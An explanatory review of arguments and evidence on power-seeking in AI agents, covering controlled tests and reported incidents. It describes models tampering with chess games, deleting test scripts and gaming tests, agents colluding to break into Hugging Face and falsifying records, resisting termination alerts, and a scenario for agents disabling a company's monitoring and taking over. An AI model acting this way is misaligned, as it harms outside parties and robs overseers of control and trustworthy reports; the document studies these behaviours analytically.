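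Ngo worried mostly about systems trained mainly on open-ended tasks, which he thought were a long way off because feedback on long projects arrives slowly. Yudkowsky doubted that slow feedback would hold developers back for long, since setting a hard problem usually takes less work than solving it. He agreed with one version of Ngo's view that other kinds of training were safer, but he thought this was only because their tasks were bounded.

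### Soares on wanting

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, put the case against bounded goals more directly in his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of what it feels, if anything. A blender that blends apples doesn't want anything. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

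Soares argues that long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so a system can finish them reliably only if it returns to its target after every setback. That is all he means by "wanting", so the ability to finish such projects is almost the same thing as wanting in his sense. On this view, a system that is good at removing obstacles in general would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

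Soares separately claims, with less argument, that an AI's target may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good food, warmth and friends who admired them, and they later invented birth control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Yudkowsky, develops both claims into a case that nobody should build superhuman AI with current methods.

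Soares counts chess as a small case of wanting, because an engine steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves. But the engine is also the clearest evidence that the kind of obstacle matters. Stockfish can overcome almost any resistance on the board, but it can't overcome obstacles outside the game, and making it stronger at chess doesn't change this. If Soares is right about open-ended work, the reason is that such work presents obstacles of every kind.

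Some evidence supports the part of his argument about ability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench. The results are preliminary, and differences in release date may have inflated the correlation. Adapting to a setback within a task also doesn't require a goal outside it.

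A later review beneath Soares's post lists some ways a system could be good at long projects without being dangerous. It might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that ahead of the project when the two conflict. Its drive to finish might never make turning on its owners look attractive. Or people could keep making the long-term decisions themselves, as Drexler proposes. The reviewer thinks all of these face many challenges, but Soares's argument doesn't rule them out.

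### Grace on degrees of goal-directedness

Soares's argument raises the question of how strongly a system must want things to do a given job. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the arguments for catastrophe usually assume an extreme degree. A utility maximiser, the extreme case, always does whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. For many such sets of preferences, every resource in the universe is of some use, so the maximiser has a reason to control everything.

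Grace describes a range of systems that aim to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. At one end is an ordinary thermostat, and a cleverer one also opens and closes the windows. Far along the range is a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to control the temperature. A system well short of that could still be very useful. For example, a robot with a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to make houses tidy.

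The same could be true of much more sophisticated systems. Grace imagines one that tries to make Walmart profitable by making strategic plans and forecasting what competitors will do. It doesn't manipulate everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because its designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Such a system would meet all four conditions to some extent and still not take every opportunity they create.

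Commercial pressure might favour weaker goal-directedness. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules predictably to people who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw, and a maximiser with slightly wrong preferences would be a troublesome product. Grace accepts that there are also pressures towards stronger goal-directedness, including arguments that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent. But nobody had measured how strong those pressures are, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take.

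Researchers now commonly treat agency as a matter of degree. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that profiles each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Stockfish, for example, would rank high on efficacy at chess and very low on generality.

Part of Grace's case has become much less convincing. Grace described one possible future in which most demand was for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about. Companies now put a lot of effort into agents that carry out long projects, like those METR assessed. The Walmart example is still more convincing, because an agent can work on a project for days and still be nothing like a maximiser.

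### Open-ended work with bounded goals

The two sides agree about Stockfish, and Yudkowsky readily accepted that systems can beat people at quite a few tasks without being able to even try to take over the world. They disagree about whether a system can do hard, open-ended work, such as running a company for years, without having goals beyond the task.

Critics of Soares's post think a language model can help with a long project without having any long-term aim of its own. In their example, the model is only asked what to do next, given the latest setback. A person or a simple program keeps the long-term aim and asks again after every step, like a manager who gives an employee new work each week. Defenders of the post reply that the model and the program together still steer towards a target, so the combination wants something even if the model doesn't. A comment on *Ability to solve long-horizon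 tasks correlates with wanting* goes further and argues that language models in such arrangements already want things to some degree.

Both descriptions can be true of the same system. The arrangement is useful because the owner can read and change the long-term aim. That advantage is lost if the model has aims of its own that affect its answers, or if it will suggest any step that works, including breaking into a computer.

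Keeping the goal within the task therefore isn't enough if the task is only to maximise a number. Russell's robot has no goal beyond fetching coffee. OpenAI's agents may likewise have had no goal beyond their task when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The agent running a business has to keep trying when a supplier refuses but give up when its owner refuses, although both refusals reduce profit. Chess doesn't require this distinction because the program rejects illegal moves.

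Whether an agent learns the distinction depends on what its training rewards. Suppose it earns 100 points for a project if it respects a spending limit and 120 if it breaks the limit, minus 100 if reviewers catch the violation. If they catch violations with probability c, breaking the limit earns 120 − 100c points on average. Training would therefore strengthen the habit of breaking the limit if c is below 20%, and the habit of respecting it if c is higher. The agent could become equally skilled at running the business either way.

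## Controlled tests of power-seeking in language models

Researchers can't tell from an agent's skill at a task whether it will respect the task's limits, so they have tested language models for this directly. Misbehaviour rates ranged from zero to more than a third, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the tests were set up.

### Power in adventure games

An early attempt was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of text adventures in which an agent reads a scene and picks its next action from a menu. The agent earns points for reaching the game's goals, while labels on the scenes keep track of how much power it gains and how much harm it does. *Power* here means the ability to influence the game world, and the benchmark adds up four kinds of it, as *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains:

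$$\text{Power} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{wellbeing}} + E_{\text{influence}}\right)$$

Here k is the number of times the agent plays. The four terms cover physical energy, money, effects on characters' well-being and effects on social status.

*AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained purely to collect points collected the most and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and reaching its goals. But if scheming is the way to win the throne in a story, an agent instructed to win has to scheme. The formula for measuring power-seeking also doesn't subtract the power that the goal requires, so much of what it counts is closer to a chess engine capturing a queen than to an agent keeping an administrator account it wasn't supposed to have.

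*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely safety measures like this one follow general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues used the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks as a capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with various safety measures. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to look safer.

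| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising what is right in everyday situations) | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | −0.46 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |

The more capable models knew more about ethics but took more power in the games. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.46 is unlikely to be due to chance, though capability accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the rankings. MACHIAVELLI scores also differed little between models. Part of the correlation could reflect skill at the games, since better players may reach more scenes where they can gain money or influence. The models tested included Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's models.

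### Models that were losing at chess

In early 2025 Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing chess. The models also had access to the computer that ran the game. TIME reported how often each tried to tamper with the game when the researchers gave no hint that it could:

| Model | Tried to tamper | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
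| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | 0% |
| o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B-Preview | 0% | 0% |

This test doesn't support the idea that excellence at a game leads to ambition, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that a machine will do anything to win. The models tampered because they were bad at chess, and they were able to because they were skilled with computers. A model that could beat Stockfish on the board would have had no reason to cheat.

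The instruction left some room for interpretation. In one trial, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The 37% therefore partly measures how the model read a loose instruction in a hopeless position. A prompt that explicitly ruled out interference might have produced a lower figure.

OpenAI's o1 was more powerful than o1-preview but never tried to tamper, so tampering did not simply increase with capability. Palisade's Dmitrii Volkov thinks OpenAI may have tightened the model's safeguards, which could also explain why o1-preview's rate dropped between the preliminary and final tests. His colleague Jeffrey Ladish regards all the numbers as approximate because companies change their models without telling anyone. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers thought the cheating at chess showed that nobody had yet worked out how to make agents trustworthy,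 but they cautioned that it doesn't mean machines are about to take over.

### Routine work on a server

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used a setting much more like ordinary work. Each model administered a Linux computer inside a sealed-off container and had ten tasks to do in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. The model could see the names of the remaining tasks, and after each attempt it saw which automated tests it had passed. It wrote its reasoning separately from its commands.

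One task was to create a user called "auditor" who could read the system's logs but not change them. A model would be seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted, passwordless administrator rights, which the task didn't require but which could be useful later. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the record and looked for five behaviours: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment beyond the task, and concealment.

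Azarm and colleagues varied two things. In half the runs they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and in half they warned that they would review its work for shortcuts. Seven models did ten runs in each of the four conditions, 2,800 tasks in all. The judge flagged 51 of them, or 1.82%:

| | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
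| **No threat** | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| **Threat of termination** | 1.00% | 2.14% |

If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat should have raised the rate of flagged tasks. It didn't. With the threat, 7 of 700 tasks (1.00%) were flagged, compared with 14 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat when its pass rate was 69%, saying openly that it would repair earlier failures to get above 70%. The judge counted this as self-preservation, although few people would be alarmed by an employee who redid poor work to keep a job.

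### Correcting the judge

Two human annotators reviewed all 51 flagged tasks and agreed with the judge on 40. Azarm and colleagues then corrected the rate with a standard formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

$\hat p$ is the share of tasks the judge flagged, $q_0$ is the chance that it clears an innocent task, and $q_1$ is the chance that it catches a genuine case. The judge cleared 2,749 innocent tasks and wrongly flagged 11, so $q_0$ is 2,749/2,760, or 0.996. Azarm and colleagues set $q_1$ to 1, which gives

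$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.0182 + 0.9960 - 1}{0.9960} \approx 0.0143$$

This is the same as dividing the 40 confirmed cases by 2,800, and its weak point is the assumption that the judge missed nothing. The annotators read 51 of the unflagged tasks and an unspecified number of others, found no misses, and assumed there were none in the rest. On its own, a clean sample of 51 is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%, or roughly 160 undetected cases, four times the number confirmed. The judge was also instructed to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, which lowers the rate further.

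Azarm and colleagues ran a positive control to check that the judge could recognise power-seeking. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on after a termination signal. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. This 100% rate is not directly comparable with the 1.82% figure, because the first counts runs and the second counts tasks. The average power-seeking score in the control was 0.093, compared with 0.060 for the same model without those instructions, so the judge seems to have flagged about one task in each ten-task run. The control shows that the judge notices blatant cases, but how often it misses subtle ones is still unknown.

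The measured rate of power-seeking also depends on how the term is defined. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with an agreed code, that ordered it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers define power-seeking to include evading oversight and resisting termination, yet they recorded these refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification". Including them would have raised the overall rate considerably. However, Opus treated the alerts as forged because they arrived as ordinary user messages, and we would want a careful administrator to be suspicious of a forged order. The researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so the alert was a poor test of whether it would obey a real one.

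### Scores of stronger and weaker models

Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest corrected rate, 5.56%, and accounted for more than half of the power-seeking in the corrected figures. However, Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. The model saw the names of later tasks in the queue, made up instructions for them and started work. This is undesirable in an administrator, but it looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain control. The correction didn't remove this effect because it used the same error rate for every model.

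Grok-4's rate was 0.78%. For the other five models, the rate can be compared with the share of tasks they completed, which varied between conditions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20–38% | 0.28% |

The two most successful models in the table have the two highest rates, and in each of the three families with two models, the flagship has a higher rate than the cheaper model. But each model did only 400 tasks, so GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5-mini comes from about six cases against one, and Grok-4's lead over Grok-4 Fast from about three against none. Either difference could be chance. The Gemini gap is too large to be chance, but hallucination may explain much of it. Seven models are too few to show whether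 power-seeking rises with ability.

A weak model may also score low because it gives up. Grok-4 Fast typically tried a hard task for four or five turns before moving on, and none of its 1,576 commands touched the folder that held the tests. GPT-5.2, by contrast, deleted the test script after failing for 15 turns to set up a server. Azarm and colleagues also scored such reward hacking separately from power-seeking, and the two GPT models did it most.

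Across all the models, the judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer attempts contain more commands, which give more chances to do something wrong, and Gemini's hallucinations also contributed to the difference. Still, an agent that can work on a problem for days will have far more of those chances than one that stops after five turns.

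### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a program rather than an AI judge for its main results. The program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken a particular shortcut. In one of the seven tasks, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline. It could request priority through the official procedure or submit the job under another account with higher privileges.

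The researchers ran each task in eight versions, changing one condition at a time. Ten models did every version three times, which gave 1,680 samples. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in 29 of 1,344 samples (2.2%). The totals include samples from two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so not every case was a violation.

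The rate rose most when the researchers blocked the official route, so that the model could complete the task only by breaking the rules. It was then 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, or 33 extra cases in 210 samples. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Most of the models usually took the permitted route while it worked, and some broke the rules when the alternative was to report failure. This is what we'd expect if they cared a lot about finishing the task and somewhat less about the rules. The behavior doesn't require any interest in power for its own sake, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes an action and not its cause.

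Checking the computer's state avoids the judge's mistakes, but it catches only shortcuts the designers thought of in advance. The 5.1% also can't be compared directly with the 1.43% from *SysAdmin*, because each figure depends on how tempting the designers made the tasks.

### Settings designed to produce misbehaviour

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that the first versions of their tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to change the settings until some appeared. They believe this is common in the field. Changing the settings this way is reasonable for finding a weakness but works badly for finding its cause.

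Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time whatever the setting. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model faces replacement, and runs each 50 times. There is about an 85% chance that at least one version will show misbehavior in two or more runs, an apparent rate of 4% or higher. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat of replacement, and sees the rate fall back to about 1%. The rate would also have fallen after an irrelevant change, so the drop is not evidence that the model was protecting itself.

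Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying out their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. They then varied 12 features of 11 office-like scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant could hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. The researchers collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, and AI judges classified the behaviour. They measured each effect as a change in odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%.

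Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affected whether breaking the rules would serve the model's ends. They included a threat to the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether the action would work. The theory of instrumental convergence implies that features like these should matter. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and how far the instructions encouraged independence. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. Overall, strategic features didn't matter more in more capable models. Those models did tend to be more sensitive to a conflict of goals, but they varied a lot.

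That result makes it hard to justify quoting a single rate for a model. If an instruction to act independently changes the rate as much as a conflict of goals does, the rate depends as much on the prompt as on the model. The result also weakens the case for treating each violation as calculated.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that leading models can reason about being evaluated and that some behave differently when they do. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat a melodramatic scenario as fiction and play the villain. Mundane tasks like those in *SysAdmin* probably reduce both effects. Azarm and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model can adapt to a test without writing that down. METR gave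 propensity benchmarks little weight in its assessment of agents.

### Misbehaviour that spread from coding tasks

All these tests measure models as their developers released them. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on how training could make a model's tendencies worse. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere. They reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

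Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They measured misbehaviour in several invented scenarios. In one, an AI trading assistant learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can frame someone. The misalignment scores rose at about the time the models learned to cheat.

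In some runs, the model never learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour score didn't rise. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a repaired version of the same tasks, and those models ended with lower misbehaviour scores than the ones that cheated. So practice at programming didn't spread the misbehaviour. An automatic test may give full marks both to an honest program and to one that games the test, so the two kinds of training can look alike from the outside. A high score on coding tasks would be more worrying if the developer had let the model get it by cheating.

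Inoculation prompting limited the spread of misbehavior most reliably in Anthropic's experiment. This method adds a statement to the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer violates its instructions, which seems to prevent a wider disregard for rules. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained this way scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so the method's effectiveness may depend on the model or the details of training.

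Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had seen no such documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking the model about its views alone would not have revealed that the treatment had failed.

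The scenarios in this experiment are more theatrical than a task like adding a user to a server, and an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all of them. The scores are therefore better for comparing models trained in different ways than for estimating how often any of them would frame a colleague in a real firm. The experiment could also have missed some misbehaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide misbehaviour of this kind so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger.

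### Steady goals and scattered errors

The usual picture of a dangerous AI system is of one that pursues a wrong goal steadily over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested part of that picture by measuring whether models fail in consistent ways. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error is entirely bias. If its answers are scattered over several options, part of the error is variance. Together the two make up the total:

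$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, its error is 0.10 and its incoherence is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.04, its error is only 0.045, but its incoherence is 0.89. A model can therefore be more incoherent than another even when its bias and variance are both lower.

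Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on questions from the MMLU exam. They judged a question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Error fell with size on both easy and hard questions. Incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on all the questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

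Incoherence rose more clearly with the length of a model's reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the rise.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable systems doing hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This counts against the idea that making a model bigger will turn it into a single-minded planner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strayed into tasks nobody had assigned, fits their description well.

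But most of the evidence comes from questions and coding tasks with a known right answer. A model that gets a physics question wrong in five different ways wasn't pursuing any goal. Scattered behaviour can also serve a steady goal, as when a burglar tries a different window each night. And averaging four independent answers would reduce the variance in the first example from 0.08 to 0.02 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging works on exam questions, but they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

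The researchers raise the most important limit themselves. They believe that the tasks they tested rewarded what people wanted. If a developer's reward is wrong, a more capable model may get better at pursuing it consistently, and bias would then make up most of the error. Jose and Stastny's coding tasks had a wrong reward because the tests were wrong, and by the end of training the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

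## What AI agents have done in real incidents

For its 2026 review of AI agents inside four AI companies, METR tested what the agents could do and examined what they had done. It gathered incidents from published documents, the companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests, and rated each incident on two scales. The overreach scale measured how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of the isolated environment it was supposed to work in. The deceptiveness scale measured how much the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence.

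METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Some of these actions were egregious, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. A small, well-hidden attempt could have escaped notice.

METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It didn't explain why in that review, but METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) suggests a reason. AI systems usually detect when they are being tested, and they behave better when they do. A model that breaks a rule in 2% of tests might break it in 10% of real jobs, and the tests would not reveal the difference. METR was considering simulations realistic enough to avoid this problem, but it wasn't sure anyone could build them.

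Real incidents avoid the problem only in part, because several of the most serious ones began during tests of capability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed some of its private data.

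OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents’ written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents that started cheating usually had tasks that were impossible to solve. In an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks, the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer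 worked, and less to steal answers.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. They were skilled enough to break into a company but wrongly believed they needed to. This fits METR's finding that agents were weaker at strategic judgment than at engineering.

### Access as a means to a score

The agents sought power on a large scale by taking access that their task did not permit. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. A goal as narrow as passing one test can therefore lead to unauthorised access to another company's computers. This is the closest real case to Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person only because that makes the coffee more likely to arrive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had seen milder behaviour of this kind in controlled tests,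 where models broke the rules most often when the permitted route was blocked.

The attack is not by itself evidence of power-seeking, because agents that only wanted to pass the test had a reason to do the same thing. To tell the two motives apart, we have to look at what the agents did once access no longer helped with the test. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the benchmark's targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one decided to wait, and another told the group that its access no longer worked.

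Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

This evidence favours the narrower motive but doesn't settle it. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, so nobody saw what they would have done with their access after passing the test. OpenAI also reported that agents broke into more of its own systems after 13 July, a period the investigators were not allowed to cover.

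### How close the incident came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming reading in a personal essay, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited the tests its program had to pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on general ways to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others.

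Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The operation could disable the company's monitoring and recruit more capable models as the company developed them. It could then gain control of the company as people handed over more of their work. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She also pointed out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people and could easily have done more if people had been the ones they were trying to fool.

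A simpler reading is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test, and shared work and broke into computers because doing so seemed useful. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues.

An agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice that score for others, so the simpler reading must also include the general inclination to help "peers" that Wijk and colleagues describe. One researcher told them that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents, but the investigators had no mandate to check.

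With that addition, the simpler reading explains what happened in July better. But it doesn't refute Cotra, because her scenario doesn't require agents that want power for its own sake. An agent that wants to succeed at one assignment after another could also find a permanent foothold in the company useful, and more so if its assignments were longer.

Her "more than half" is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance between cheating on a test and taking over a company. The rest of that distance also includes staying hidden for months from people looking for them, which METR had found agents could not yet do on a large scale.

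### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

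| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above 20 hours. Leaving out the cheated tasks gives three successes in six, or 50%, but with less data. METR already has little data on long tasks, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

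METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Later, in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

These results show that a benchmark score can depend on a model's propensities as well as its skill. A chess engine's score doesn't depend on any tendency to seek power, but if a model can tamper with the test or find the hidden answers, its willingness to cheat affects its score. The model that breaks the most rules may then get the top score, and someone who sees only the score can't tell whether it came from skill or cheating.

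METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because if OpenAI was catching this kind of cheating, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

That reassurance became weaker in July, when copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face about two weeks after METR published its assessment. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so its monitoring had either missed this activity or failed to stop it.

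### Other incidents and the missing base rate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believed what it was told would have thought its targets were simulated too, so these cases are weaker evidence of disregard for limits than the Hugging Face attack.

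Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, partly with Claude as the reviewer, and found no other cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic had found the first three cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. Neither figure is a base rate for power-seeking, because nobody knows how many of the models had a real opportunity and noticed it.

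The Hugging Face figures also depend on which agents are counted. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. Some of the rest may have cheated without joining the attack, and others may never have found the board.

A later Anthropic report covers less serious incidents on live websites, including those of government agencies. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Mythos 5 bypassed a fee on a state agency's site to get data for a statistics task. That fits the pattern METR described, in which an agent oversteps to finish its work. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that had been told to perform example tasks on random pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip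 about an unsolved homicide. The tip gave the model no power, and an incident like this can be harmful without being evidence of ambition or great ability.

All these cases are public because a company chose to disclose them or someone else discovered them. Moody describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before it became public. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The experts want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

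Outside reviews can have similar restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Most of the evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. METR thinks this is informative because leading models need to reason in words to do hard tasks. The July agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even when falsifying other records. But Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and as a reviewer it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

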